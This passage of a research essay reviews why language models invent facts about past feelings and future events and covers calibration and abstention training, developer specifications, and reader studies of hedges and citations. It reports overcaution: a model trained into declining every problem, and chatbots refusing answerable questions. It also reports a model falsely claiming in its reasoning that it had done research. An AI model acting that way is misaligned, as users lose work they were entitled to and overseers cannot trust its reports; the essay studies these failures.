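The small models typically identified athletes correctly but added achievements that never happened, such as a world championship for the footballer Robert Lewandowski. No measure of internal activity reliably separated the famous athletes a model described correctly from those it got wrong. This supports the first half of the hypothesis, that a network can register a name as familiar without having the particular fact.

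It can't support the second half, because these models had no working default of declining to answer that could be suppressed. In 2,520 answers about real and invented athletes, they declined twice and hedged once. The models had a signal for unfamiliar names but almost never acted on it. Whether post-training connects that signal to abstention evidently varies a great deal between model families.

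*Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) asked models to choose between two scientists, and they hallucinated less often when the wrong choice was the more famous one. The wrong scientist was more famous in 61% of all questions, but in only 45% to 57% of those where the model hallucinated. This is evidence against a crude preference for famous names, but it doesn't test the suppressed default, because a model that must pick one of two people isn't deciding whether to abstain.

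None of these experiments included questions about what a person felt. Researchers could ask a model what famous and obscure people felt at moments for which no record survives. If the hypothesis is right, the known-person features should be more active for the famous people, the model should invent more feelings for them, and weakening those features should make it decline to answer.

### Whether the architecture leaves any choice

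In *How Large Language Models are Designed to Hallucinate*, Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025) argue that no amount of training will solve the problem. They blame the transformer, the network design behind most current language models. They write that it has "no option to suspend, defer, or abstain", because it has to add a next word that fits the words before it.

One explanation draws on the philosopher Martin Heidegger, who held that people understand things by living among them, in time, in some mood, and with their own concerns. A transformer relates words only to other words. On this view, later training and web search can hide fabrications but never remove their cause, and failures should cluster in questions that depend on time, mood or a person's situation, such as questions about past minds, which depend on all three.

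A language model must produce a next word, but that word can be the start of "I don't know." Claude 3.5 Haiku is the same network whether it continues with pickleball or says it has no record of Batkin. Kalai and colleagues point out that people also produce one word at a time, and that anyone could build a system that never fabricates by giving it a fixed list of answers, a calculator, and "I don't know" for everything else. In their view, fabrication is inevitable only for base models. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* also argues that models can abstain.

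Ackermann and Emanuilov's evidence is also weaker than their claim. In five of their seven case studies, GPT-4 finishes a story from a given opening. In one, a woman sits alone in a dark room listening to the rain, and GPT-4 has her wonder about the gas bill and decide to watch a comedy special. That may be clumsy writing, but it contains no false statement about anyone. In their experiment with twelve models, adding a disclaimer to the prompt made most of them produce less language about preserving themselves, even though their architecture stayed the same.

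Their worry is partly sound. An abstention is also a likely continuation, and a model can learn to produce one where it doesn't belong. One of Waddington's chatbots said it could not process a document whose title and date it had just identified. Training a model to write "I don't know" more often helps only if it does so when it lacks the knowledge. Ferrando and colleagues' results are encouraging because refusals in Gemma 2 depended partly on a signal that tracks what the model can recall. The Polish models show that this connection between refusal and missing knowledge doesn't form by itself.

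### Questions without a right answer

The statistical argument depends on classifying every plausible statement as either valid or an error. This works for a birthday but not well for "Napoleon was afraid when he shrugged," which may well be true or false, though nobody can tell which. There may be no true answer to whether he would have won if Grouchy had kept the Prussians away.

The bound is also weaker for feelings. Only one date can be somebody's birthday, so *V*/*E*, the ratio of valid answers to errors, is tiny. But a person can feel proud, tired and frightened at once. If 5 of 20 possible descriptions of a mood would be fair, *V*/*E* is 5/15, and the guaranteed minimum error rate drops by 33 percentage points. If 10 of the 20 would be fair, the bound disappears. A model could then describe feelings with few outright falsehoods and still have no evidence for its descriptions.

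A grader with no answer key also can't penalize errors. A test could get around this by making "no one recorded it" the right answer. That would reward abstention, but only for moments whose records specialists have already searched.

If "no one recorded it" is the only valid answer, the theorem also gives no reason to expect fabrication. It assumes the training text contains no errors, so every text that addressed the question would say the answer is unknown. A model could learn that pattern as easily as it learns grammar, and models seem to have done so with famous unsolved problems.

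Training text about past minds often includes feelings that writers imagined. Hugo wrote that Napoleon spoke "cheerfully" before the battle, and thousands of novels, films and popular biographies supply feelings in the same way. Kalai and colleagues list errors in the training text as a separate cause of fabrication, but don't analyse it formally because a model can obviously repeat what it has learned. It is probably a minor cause of invented birthdays, but it may be the main cause of invented inner states. If so, we would expect models to invent feelings more freely for Napoleon, whom novelists have written about for two centuries, than for an equally well-documented general whom novelists have ignored.

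## Training a model to state its confidence or decline

Grading answers only as right or wrong rewards guessing, but developers can change the grading. In reinforcement learning, a model answers the same question several times, a program grades each attempt, and training makes the better-scoring attempts more likely. Researchers have used this method to reward models for stating their confidence accurately and, in other work, for declining to answer.

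### Rewarding an accurate number

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained a model to write an answer and then its confidence *q*, a number from 0 to 1. Their method is called RLCR, short for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. It scores each response as

reward = correctness − (correctness − *q*)²

where correctness is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The squared part is the Brier score, applied to the model's confidence in its own answer. Suppose an answer has a 60% chance of being right:

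| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.51 | −0.09 | 0.27 |
| 0.6 | 0.84 | −0.36 | 0.36 |
| 0.9 | 0.99 | −0.81 | 0.27 |
| 1 | 1 | −1 | 0.20 |

The model gets the highest average reward by stating 0.6. In general, if the chance of being right is *p*, the average reward is *p*² − (*p* − *q*)², which reaches its maximum of *p*² when *q* equals *p*. Since *p*² grows with *p*, the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. Guessing a stranger's birthday with full confidence loses about 0.99 points on average.

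The reward needs both parts because, with the Brier score alone, a model could get a perfect score by giving a deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0. Not every scoring rule could replace the Brier score. With a logarithmic penalty, an honest fifty-fifty answer would score 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, so a deliberately wrong answer, which scores 0, would again score higher.

Damani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 20,000 questions that each require facts from two paragraphs. Each question came with eight paragraphs, but the researchers had removed one or both of the necessary ones for two-thirds of the questions. They tested the model on held-out questions of the same kind and on six other datasets, including trivia, science and mathematics. To measure calibration, they sorted the answers into ten groups by stated confidence and averaged the gap between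 each group's confidence and the share of its answers that were right.

| | Right, same kind of question | Calibration error | Right, six other sets | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

RLCR barely reduced accuracy and nearly eliminated the calibration error on familiar questions. On unfamiliar ones, ordinary training made calibration worse, while RLCR roughly halved the error. The reward mattered much more than the instructions. Telling the ordinarily trained model to analyse its uncertainty before giving a number reduced its error on familiar questions only from 0.37 to 0.34.

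An error of 0.21 is still large, since stated confidence was off by about 21 percentage points on average. On unfamiliar questions, the model's confidence in rival answers also tended to add up to more than 1, the same inconsistency as in the example about people on Mars. RLCR also always requires an answer, so a model trained this way would presumably still name a feeling for Napoleon's shrug, with low stated confidence.

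### Rewarding a safe way out

In *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026) give the model the option of stopping. Their method, GracefulRL, ranks success above fallback and fallback above error. A fallback is a safe alternative that depends on the task, such as writing "I don't know" in mathematics, or avoiding the mines without finishing the board in the game Minesweeper.

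The simplest way to train this is to give 1 point for success, 0 for an error and *c*, a value between 0 and 1, for a fallback. With *c* = 0.4, an attempt is worth making only if its chance of success is above 40%. This is the rule Kalai and colleagues propose for tests, with the points shifted so that errors earn nothing and abstaining earns something.

The rule is sound, but training on it can keep a model from improving when it could have learned to solve more problems. Suppose a model can solve 10% of the problems when training starts. Attempts earn 0.1 points on average and declining earns 0.4, so training makes declining more likely on almost every problem. Once the model declines 99% of the time, it makes very few attempts and has hardly any successes to learn from. Arora and colleagues prove that the adjustments from training shrink in proportion to the share of responses that are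 still attempts, so training barely changes a model that almost always declines.

They saw this happen in a maze where a small network could either look for the goal or retreat to a safe square nearby. With *c* at 0.3 or higher, standard training soon produced a network that always retreated. With *c* at 0.1, the network learned never to retreat. A language model with 1.7 billion parameters, trained on mathematics with *c* at 0.4, ended up declining every training problem.

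GracefulRL replaces the average reward with

(1 − *c*) × log(probability of success) + *c* × log(1 − probability of error)

A logarithm responds to proportional changes, which is what a stuck model needs. Take a model that declines nearly everything and never makes an error, with *c* = 0.4, and suppose that it doubles its share of solved problems:

| Share solved | Gain in average reward | Gain in the logarithmic objective |
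|---|---|---|
| From 1% to 2% | 0.006 | 0.42 |
| From 0.1% to 0.2% | 0.0006 | 0.42 |

The gain in average reward shrinks as success gets rarer, but the logarithmic gain stays the same, so training still encourages the model to try. The other half of the formula rewards the model for avoiding errors, whether it solves the problem or declines it. If every attempt at a problem fails, only this half affects training, pushing the model towards declining that problem.

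The new objective allows slightly more long shots than the original rule. Suppose attempts at one problem succeed with a fixed probability *p*, and the model can only choose how often to try. The objective is then highest if the model always tries when *p* is at least *c*, and tries a fraction (1 − *c*)/(1 − *p*) of the time when *p* is lower. With *c* = 0.8 and *p* = 0.1, that is about 22% of the time. Occasionally one of these attempts succeeds, and the model can learn from it.

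### The result on competition mathematics

Arora and colleagues trained a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters on about 17,000 mathematics problems. They added one of five sentences to each problem, from an instruction to always attempt an answer (*c* = 0) to "Be quite careful and avoid guessing" (*c* = 0.8). A user can therefore choose how cautious the trained model is.

On problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition, the model gave wrong answers 79.1% of the time at *c* = 0 and 8.9% at *c* = 0.8, while its success rate fell by only 3.1 percentage points. It got at most 20.9% of the problems right at *c* = 0, so at *c* = 0.8 it got at most 17.8% right and declined at least 73%. Up to two-thirds of the answers it gave at *c* = 0.8 were right, compared with about a fifth at *c* = 0. But the 3.1-point drop is at least a seventh of its success rate at *c* = 0.

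GracefulRL also did better than RLCR combined with a rule that discards low-confidence answers. In these tests, RLCR's accuracy on the AIME peaked early in training and then declined, while its Brier score kept improving. This is consistent with the mathematics behind RLCR, which identifies the best response but doesn't guarantee that training will find it. Damani and colleagues saw almost no loss of accuracy in their main comparison, so the decline may depend on the model and the questions.

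The grader scores only the final answer, so false statements can remain in the reasoning before it. In one printed example, the model declines to answer a problem about making change with coins. In its reasoning, it writes "Upon researching, I find that" and then gives a rule for when a certain method fails. The model had done no research, and the rule is wrong even for one cent. Jung and Gonen also found invented facts in some abstentions by other models.

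### From problems with answers to questions without them

Both methods require grading the model against the right answer, so developers can't use them on questions about Napoleon's shrug or predictions about 2200. They can only train a model on questions with known answers and hope it will be equally careful about the rest.

Arora and colleagues tested this by giving their mathematics model 8,220 questions from *AbstentionBench*. They reported F1, which combines precision *P* and recall *R* as 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*) and is high only if both are high. The model's average F1 rose from 0.472 at *c* = 0.2 to 0.677 at *c* = 0.8. A Qwen model of the same size with ordinary post-training scored 0.590.

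Every problem in the training set had an answer, and the model learned to decline the ones that were too hard for it. It is encouraging that some of that caution carried over to questions that nobody could answer. Kirichenko and colleagues had found that reasoning training made models abstain less, so the reward for declining may explain the different result here.

However, a program that declined every question would have an F1 of about 0.62 over the whole sample, with a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.447, because about 44.7% of the questions were unanswerable. The published score of 0.677 is not far above that, though the comparison is rough because the published scores are averages over 20 sets of questions. The F1 score alone can't show how much of the improvement came from recognizing unanswerable questions and how much came from declining more questions of every kind.

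The comparison with the ordinary Qwen model is also uneven. The researchers counted the trained model's abstentions by searching for the exact words "I don't know", but used another language model to identify the ordinary model's abstentions. They also instructed the trained model to write "I don't know" if it was not confident, and such an instruction can help on its own. The effect of more caution also varied between sets of questions.

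Damani and colleagues' model became better calibrated on subjects it had not trained on, but all of those questions had checkable answers, so the improvement may not extend to claims that no one can grade.

### Declining to report on an invented future

When there is no answer key, researchers can invent a subject so that they know a model can't have learned about it. Zheng, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Parallel Universes for Temporal Evaluation and Knowledge Updating in LLMs*, made up 41 events dated 2030 to 2035, including a Typhoon Kael and a complete football World Cup. They mainly wanted to study how models learn new facts, but they also wanted the models to admit ignorance about anything they had not been taught.

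The training used preference pairs, each consisting of a question with a preferred and a rejected answer. Training on these pairs raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. Some questions concerned unknown events, and others asked for details that no training text supplied, such as the exact temperature during a hurricane. For these questions, the preferred answer admitted ignorance and the rejected one was confidently made up.

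Such pairs made up 20% of the final mix. Another 30% dealt with facts the model was supposed to learn, and the rejected answers in these pairs included needless abstentions. The remaining 50% were general examples of good and bad answers.

The researchers then asked 258 questions about events and details that the models had never been taught. After training on 542 invented facts, Llama 3.1 8B abstained on 83.3% of these questions, up from 81.0%, and Gemma 3 4B abstained on 74.8%, up from 66.7%. OLMo 3 7B got worse, falling from 77.1% to 65.9%.

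These modest changes understate the effect of the pairs. In a smaller experiment with Llama, training only on articles about the invented events reduced abstention from 83% to 1.4%. Once the model had learned to report some events of the 2030s as fact, it would apparently report almost anything about those years. The full training, including the pairs, brought abstention back to 83%, although another table in the paper gives 70% for what seems to be the same recipe.

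The order of the training data strongly affected how often the model abstained. When the researchers switched between event pairs and general examples at every training step, abstention fell to 2.9%, compared with 83% when they switched every hundred steps or so. They suspect that frequent switching diluted the examples of abstention. A developer who tested only the model's knowledge could easily miss the drop in abstention, because the version that almost never abstained was the most accurate on the invented facts.

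The method also doesn't teach a model to offer a forecast, because its abstention pairs contrast an admission of ignorance with an invention. In 2026, for example, a chatbot should decline to say who won the 2034 World Cup, but it can reasonably give probabilities for who will win.

### Planned events and completed ones

A model can report a plan for a future event as fact, as long as it doesn't say the event has happened. In *Teaching Large Language Models When Not to Know*, Ding, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained models on this distinction. They asked a model to answer as if it were an earlier date, had GPT-5.4 criticize answers that used later knowledge, and trained smaller models to write such critiques.

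In one example, a model had to state five facts about the 2020 Summer Olympics as of 1 January 2020. The critique accepts that the opening ceremony "was planned for July 24, 2020" but rejects the statement that the torch relay "began on March 26, 2020", because on 1 January the relay was only scheduled. The relay did not begin on 26 March, because the organizers had postponed the Games two days earlier over the pandemic, and it started a year later. The model had presented a plan as something that happened, and GPT-4o's answer about Biden and Xi carries the same risk.

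After training, the models answered directly, without writing a critique first. Ding and colleagues tested them on two tasks, asking in one for the exact date of an unexpected event that happened after the pretended date, and in the other for several facts about a topic. An answer counted as a leak if it used information from after the pretended date.

| | Dates leaked | Facts leaked | Facts accurate |
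|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, no extra training | 76.75% | 21.82% | 61.67% |
| Trained to imitate good answers | 35.50% | 20.79% | 62.18% |
| Trained on critiques | 0.75% | 14.04% | 66.24% |
| GPT-5.4, no extra training | 22.25% | 13.28% | 81.37% |

The critiques had to be about time, since the model trained on critiques that checked only whether statements were true still leaked 22.01% of its facts. A version with 14 billion parameters also improved, from 69.8% to 5.8% on dates and from 23.3% to 11.8% on facts.

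The 0.75% figure should be interpreted cautiously because the pretended date in the date questions always came before the event, so "I don't know" was always an acceptable reply. A model that had learned to reply this way to every such question would leak nothing. The task that asked for several facts is a better test because it also measures accuracy, and the improvement there was smaller but real.

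The models Ding and colleagues tested had often learned the later events and had to leave them out, which is a different problem from not knowing the future. A model asked about next year may make something up. The distinction between "is scheduled for" and "took place on" should still be useful there, but these results don't show how well a model would apply it to an event missing from its training data.

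### Questions the model could have answered

A model trained to decline will sometimes withhold an answer it could have given. When Zheng and colleagues raised the proportion of abstention pairs from 10% to 50%, abstention rose by nearly 53%, while accuracy on answerable questions fell by 6.2%. This trade-off is worthwhile if a wrong answer does much more harm than a missing one.

Models can also be too cautious about questions that seem to concern the future. Zheng and colleagues gave untrained models facts about the invented events and asked about likely consequences, and the models declined to answer 44% of the time. Some of those refusals may have been reasonable, since the facts did not state the consequences. But historians and forecasters need to go beyond the stated facts to be useful.

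Training a model to be cautious can also help it succeed. In Minesweeper, a model trained with *c* = 0.5 finished 77.4% of the boards, while a model that earned nothing for staying safe finished 67.4%. The rate of fatal errors, such as hitting a mine, was also lower, at 6.0% compared with 17.0%. Arora and colleagues suggest that safe play kept the model in positions from which it could still win. The result may not carry over to an essay question about a dead person, because the model would have no later chance to succeed.

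Training GracefulRL to be cautious also takes a lot of computation. In the maze, at the most cautious setting, the network still collapsed into always retreating when it made 16 or 32 attempts per update, and it needed 64 to avoid this.

Another drawback of GracefulRL is that it rewards the same answer, "I don't know", whether the model can't solve a problem or nobody can. The user then can't tell a case like Setsuko's diary from one like Napoleon's shrug. A reward that distinguished the two would need a grader that could identify which problems nobody can solve.

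### Practising on recorded feelings

Developers could make the training questions more like the hard ones. Many feelings can be checked in a limited sense, because a letter or diary records what its writer claimed to feel. A model could answer questions about such passages and earn the most points for matching the document, fewer for declining, and none for contradicting it.

Sui and colleagues found that models were right 24.9% of the time about beliefs and changes of mind. At that rate, with *c* = 0.5, a model that could not tell its good guesses from its bad ones would earn twice as much by declining as by guessing, so it might learn to decline. The training would also have to include well-known diaries, so that the model still answered when it had learned what someone wrote.

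A model trained this way would still have to generalize from recorded feelings to unrecorded ones, which none of these four studies tested. Trainers could add moments for which specialists know of no record, and give the model full marks for saying that none is known. But a few hundred such moments might not be enough to change what a model has learned from novels.

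## How an answer can show its limits to the reader

Even a model with well-trained confidence scores will mislead people if the wording of its answers doesn't reflect those scores. Developers publish rules about this wording, and researchers have tested how readers respond to different versions.

### What the developers ask for

The October 2025 version of the Model Spec, OpenAI's public document on how its models should behave, has a section called "Express uncertainty" (OpenAI, 2025). It lists reasons why a model may be unsure, including that no definite answer is possible, as with "subjective experiences, private information, or historical counterfactuals", and that the question concerns the future. The section therefore applies to questions about what Napoleon was thinking when he shrugged, whether he might have won the battle without the Prussians, and people living on Mars in 2200.

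In one of its examples, which is close to a question about a past mind, a user asks why Acme Company wants to acquire XYZ Corporation. The model should pass on what reports suggest, add other possible motives, and mention that neither company has confirmed anything. OpenAI counts it as a violation to begin flatly with "Acme wants to acquire XYZ because", or to say only that it's all speculation.

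A second example, which combines an inner state with a prediction, is a user who has cheated on their girlfriend and asks whether she will ever forgive them. The model should admit that it can't predict her response and offer general advice on rebuilding trust. Saying "I'm sure she'll forgive you" breaks OpenAI's rule against white lies. Models should also leave out inessential details they are unsure of, such as Hugo's "cheerfully" in an account of Napoleon's breakfast.

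OpenAI ranks the possible outcomes but attaches no numbers to them. These made-up points follow its order:

| Outcome | Points |
|---|---|
| Confident right answer | 1 |
| Hedged right answer | 0.7 |
| No answer | 0 |
| Hedged wrong answer | −0.5 |
| Confident wrong answer | −2 |

If an answer has a probability *p* of being right, stating it flatly earns 3*p* − 2 points on average and hedging it earns 1.2*p* − 0.5. Under this scoring, a model should decline when *p* is below about 42%, hedge between 42% and 83%, and answer flatly above that. Other point values ranked in the same order would move these boundaries, and some would leave no range in which hedging is best.

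Nobody can apply this ranking to a statement about what Napoleon felt. But "no one recorded what he felt" is a statement about the surviving documents, so it can be correct, and a model's answer can include it without a hedge.

OpenAI has since revised the document. An August 2026 update clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises and added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits" (OpenAI, *Model Release Notes*). In October, the company reorganized the whole text around five values (OpenAI, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). One of these is honesty and transparency, which includes being truthful about the model's uncertainty (Newsroom America, *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values*, 2026). The October update also retired much of the detailed style guidance. Mowshowitz (2026) compared the two versions in *OpenAI Updates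 Its Model Spec* and found them similar in philosophy and practice.

A comparable document, *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), describes the values and character that Anthropic wants its Claude models to have, and Anthropic uses it in training. Claude should be calibrated, which means conveying as much confidence as the evidence justifies and no more. It should also avoid "epistemic cowardice", which means staying vague to keep out of trouble. An online guide also titled *Claude's Constitution* quotes a passage warning that the risks of being "too unhelpful or overly cautious" are as real as those of being harmful or dishonest.

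Both companies' rules would lead to much the same answer about Napoleon's shrug. The model should report the shrug, say that his thoughts are unknown, and still include his remarks at breakfast.

Under OpenAI's 2025 rules, models should express uncertainty in everyday phrases such as "I think" or "it might be", and give percentages only on request. Calibration doesn't strictly require a number. But "it might happen" is compatible with almost any probability, so nobody can check whether a model that always talks this way is calibrated.

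The rules are looser for personas. OpenAI allows untrue statements where "a reasonable user would not expect veracity", such as in role-play. Anthropic treats speaking as a character as a "performative assertion", a term Mowshowitz also applies to his own code of honesty in *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*. Both exceptions clearly cover a comic sketch in Napoleon's voice. It is much less clear that they cover a school's Anne Frank chatbot, because a reasonable pupil does expect the truth about how she died.

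All these rules describe what developers are aiming for. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) presents the Model Spec as a target, and in the 2025 version of the Spec, OpenAI acknowledged that its models did not yet fully follow it. *SpecEval* (2025) tested 16 models against their developers' published rules and found compliance gaps of up to 20%.

### Four replies to the same question

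A model that doesn't know the whole answer can fail in several ways. Karpowicz (2025), in *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models*, imagines a user asking how negotiations between two countries ended in February 2025. The model has learned that the countries were negotiating and that one wanted a trade agreement, but not how the talks ended. The table adapts his four possible replies and adds equivalent replies about Napoleon's shrug.

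| Reply | About the talks | About the shrug |
|---|---|---|
| Full abstention | I have no information about the outcome. | I don't know what Napoleon was thinking. |
| Fabrication | They agreed on a trade deal that cut tariffs by 15%. | He felt a stab of fear and hid it from his generals. |
| Partial knowledge | They were negotiating over trade, but I don't know the result. | Those present remembered a dismissive shrug. No one recorded what he was thinking. |
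| Excessive caution | I'm not certain of anything about these talks. | Nothing about that breakfast is really certain. |

The first and last replies both sound modest, but only the first is true. The overcautious reply denies knowledge the model has, so it misinforms the user about the evidence. A test that checks only for expressions of uncertainty, as *AbstentionBench* did, could give the partial and overcautious replies the same score.

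Karpowicz uses the example to introduce a mathematical result. He models the parts of a network as bidders in an auction, each using what it has learned to influence the answer. He proves that when all of them contest the same fact, no way of combining their bids can simultaneously report their knowledge truthfully, add no unwarranted confidence, keep every relevant part involved and produce the best available answer. The result holds only under stated conditions, and it concerns excess confidence, which can accompany a true answer as well as a false one.

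Karpowicz grants that the partial reply in the diplomatic example is truthful and uses what the model knows, so the example doesn't show that an honest answer is impossible. He objects that users may find this reply "irritating and unsatisfying" next to the decisive, invented one. That is a real drawback for a company that trains its models on users' ratings, but the company can choose to accept it.

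His distinction between truth and support is more useful here. A program can sometimes check whether an answer stays within what an agreed body of evidence implies, even if nobody can check whether the answer is true. Somebody still has to decide what counts as evidence. The model can say that Napoleon spoke cheerfully if Hugo's novel counts, but it has to leave out "cheerfully" if only the testimony of people at the breakfast counts.

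### An answer about Napoleon and an answer about next year

Suppose a user asks what Napoleon felt when General Reille warned him about the English infantry. A chatbot could reply:

> No one recorded what Napoleon felt at that moment. Those present remembered that he shrugged dismissively and didn't reply. That morning he had told his generals that he had ninety chances in a hundred, and he had ordered a shoulder of mutton for the evening, from which the historian Andrew Roberts infers that he expected to win. In exile that December, he said that none of his battles had seemed less doubtful, but he was speaking after he had lost this one. The shrug could still have hidden some worry.

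The shrug, the ninety chances and the order for mutton come from the record. The expectation of victory is an inference, and the sentence names the person who made it and the evidence behind it. Someone who copies that sentence into an essay will probably copy the evidence too. The opening sentence answers the question asked, so a search engine that displays only that sentence will still show that the feeling is unknown. SchoolAI's bracketed note about Anne Frank did less, because it added facts about the Holocaust but left her supposed belief unmarked.

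The answer contains no "perhaps," and it would need only one "probably" if Roberts's name were removed. It is longer and duller than the line about a stab of fear. A user who wants a scene for a novel should be able to ask for one and get it, labeled as fiction.

Forecasts need a different form. If a user asks, "Will AI soon be better than people at predicting events?", the question has no date and no test. A chatbot could supply both:

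> I think there is a 60% chance that the ten best bots, as a team, will outscore ten professional forecasters in the first Metaculus contest between two such teams in 2027. Metaculus's published results will settle this forecast, which is void if there are none by 31 December 2027. The professionals won by only 0.26 points per question in summer 2026, and the bots had been catching up.

The 60% is an illustration, and another forecaster could reasonably choose 50% or 70%. A 60% forecast has a Brier score of 0.16 if the bots win and 0.36 if they lose. If 60% is the right probability, the average is 0.24, compared with 0.40 for a flat "yes". Without the clause about a missing contest, a forecaster could argue about the result for years.

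A prediction that people will be living on Mars in 2200 can't be tested this way, but the model can still give a probability and its reasons, and add that nobody asking now is likely to see the outcome. It can also offer a nearer question that bears on the distant one, such as whether a crew will land on Mars by the end of 2040. If no crew has landed by then, the prediction for 2200 could still come true, but its probability should fall, and the model's stated reasons would make it easier to work out by how much.

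### What readers do with a hedge

A careful answer only helps if people read it differently from a careless one. Kim, Liao and colleagues tested this in *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (2024) with 404 people who answered medical questions. Some worked without help, and others saw answers from a fictional search engine built on a language model. The engine answered plainly, with first-person doubt such as "I'm not sure, but", or with impersonal doubt such as "It's not clear, but".

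First-person doubt made people less confident in the system and less inclined to agree with it, and their answers became more accurate. They seem to have improved because they followed fewer of the system's wrong answers, though they still followed some. Impersonal doubt had similar but weaker effects, which were not statistically significant.

Chatbots shouldn't write "I'm not sure" every time, because the phrase suggests that somebody else might be. That suits a question about Setsuko's diary, which her family could look up, but not one about the thought behind Napoleon's shrug. "No one recorded it" is impersonal, like "It's not clear", but it gives a reason for the doubt. The experiment didn't test whether giving a reason makes impersonal doubt more effective.

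Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2025), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, measured how well readers can tell how confident a model is in its answers. People read a model's answers to multiple-choice and trivia questions, along with its explanations, and estimated how likely each answer was to be right. The researchers compared these estimates with the model's confidence, as measured by its internal probabilities.

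People overestimated the accuracy of answers that came with the model's ordinary explanations. People also separated right answers from wrong ones less well than the model's own probabilities did. The probabilities therefore often contained useful information about uncertainty that the ordinary wording left out. When the researchers had the explanations reworded to match the model's confidence, people overestimated accuracy less, and the gap between their judgments and the model's probabilities narrowed.

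They also found that longer explanations made people more confident, even when the extra length didn't make the answers more accurate. This is a problem for anyone who wants to qualify an answer carefully, because caveats also make it longer. Readers might trust the worked answer about Napoleon a little too much just because it looks thorough.

Numbers can also help readers interpret probability words. The United Nations' climate panel uses terms such as "very likely" for set ranges of probability. In *The Interpretation of IPCC Probabilistic Statements around the World*, Budescu, Por and colleagues (2014) report that readers in 24 countries took such terms to mean probabilities closer to 50% than the panel intended. Printing the numerical range beside the words brought readers closer to the intended meaning. OpenAI's preference for words therefore seems sensible for conversation but doubtful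 for forecasts, where "likely, about 70%" is barely longer than "likely".

These experiments used questions with known answers so that the researchers could score the participants. None asked about a dead person's feelings. No one can check the thought behind the shrug, so an experiment on it would have to test something else, such as whether readers can say afterwards which parts of an answer came from witnesses.

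### Highlights and source links

A chatbot can mark the doubtful parts of an answer without changing the wording. Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making*. People researched and compared products using either an ordinary search engine or one based on a language model. Those using the language model finished faster but relied too much on it when it was wrong. Colour-coded highlights based on the model's confidence helped users notice wrong information much more often and make more accurate decisions.

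Which words a program highlights matters a good deal. In *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough* (Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues, 2025), 30 programmers worked with code suggestions from a model. They worked faster and made better-targeted corrections when the highlights marked the code they were most likely to need to edit. Highlighting the code that the model had given a low probability brought no clear benefit.

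The same problem would probably arise with feelings. A model may give "dread" a low probability only because "fear" and "unease" would have fitted equally well, and give "cheerfully" a high one because Hugo's scene is famous. A highlight based on the next word's probability would then flag "dread", where only the choice of synonym was uncertain, and miss "cheerfully", a detail Hugo invented. To be useful for history, a highlight would have to reflect whether a source supports the claim.

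Source links help readers somewhat in judging whether to rely on an answer. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 308 people. Adding an explanation to a model's answer made people rely on it more, whether it was right or wrong. Adding sources made them rely less on wrong answers. Contradictions within an explanation did too, so some readers evidently noticed the contradictions.

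But links can also raise readers' trust without supporting the answer. Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses*, showed people a chatbot's answers with no citations, one or five, some relevant and others random. People trusted answers with citations more, even when the citations were random. Those who checked the citations trusted the answers less.

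Cited sources often don't support the claims attached to them, and *HalluHard* showed this even for a model with web search. A reader who sees a link and doesn't open it may therefore become more confident in a false statement than if there had been no link. The claim would be much quicker to check if the answer quoted the few words it rests on and gave the witness's name and the date. The reader would also see that a remark came from Las Cases, whereas a bare link might make it look like Napoleon's own testimony.

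### One notice for everything, or a mark on each claim

Most chatbots already carry a notice that they can make mistakes. The notice is easy to add and covers every error, but because it applies equally to every sentence, it can't help readers tell which sentences are reliable. This was the problem with the app whose warning covered both Henry Ford's assembly line and his supposed regrets.

Suppose an answer contains ten claims, and two are invented. The Brier score can measure how closely a reader's belief in each claim matches the truth.

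| What the reader does | Average Brier score |
|---|---|
| Believes all ten claims completely | 0.20 |
| Reads a notice that a fifth of the claims are wrong, and gives each an 80% chance | 0.16 |
| Sees a mark on exactly the two invented claims, and rejects those | 0 |
| Sees marks on one invented claim and one sound one, and rejects those | 0.20 |
| Sees the same faulty marks, but knows how often they are wrong | 0.14 |

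Even an unusually exact notice helps only a little. Perfect marks remove all the error, but faulty marks don't help if the reader trusts them completely. In the last row, the reader gives each marked claim a 50% chance of being true and each unmarked claim an 87.5% chance, because one in eight unmarked claims is still invented.

When some claims carry warnings, people tend to trust the unmarked ones more. Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020) tested this with news headlines on 5,271 people in *The Implied Truth Effect*. Warnings on some false headlines made those headlines a little less believable, but made false headlines without a warning more believable. This increase in belief disappeared when the researchers also marked some true headlines as verified, because a missing mark no longer looked like approval.

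This is a reason for an answer about the past to give the basis for its sound claims as well as its doubtful ones. If a chatbot flags only Napoleon's possible worry, a reader may assume that everything else is established. A sentence with no attribution is easier to notice when the chatbot also says that people who were there reported the shrug and that Roberts inferred the confidence.

The most direct comparison of notices and marks, *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2025), had less encouraging results. Bo, Wan and Anderson gave 400 people logic questions from a law school admission test and asked them to estimate quantities from images. Participants answered alone, then saw a model's advice and answered again. Some of the advice came with a disclaimer, some had its uncertain parts highlighted, and some left out the direct answer.

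These changes made people follow bad advice less often, but they generally didn't improve appropriate reliance, which means accepting good advice as well as rejecting bad advice. In some cases, people became more confident after making the wrong choice. There is a good argument that marks on individual claims can do what a standing notice can't, but a mark that only makes readers suspicious may do no better than the notice. Much depends on whether the mark is accurate and gives readers information they can use.

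### The case against hedging

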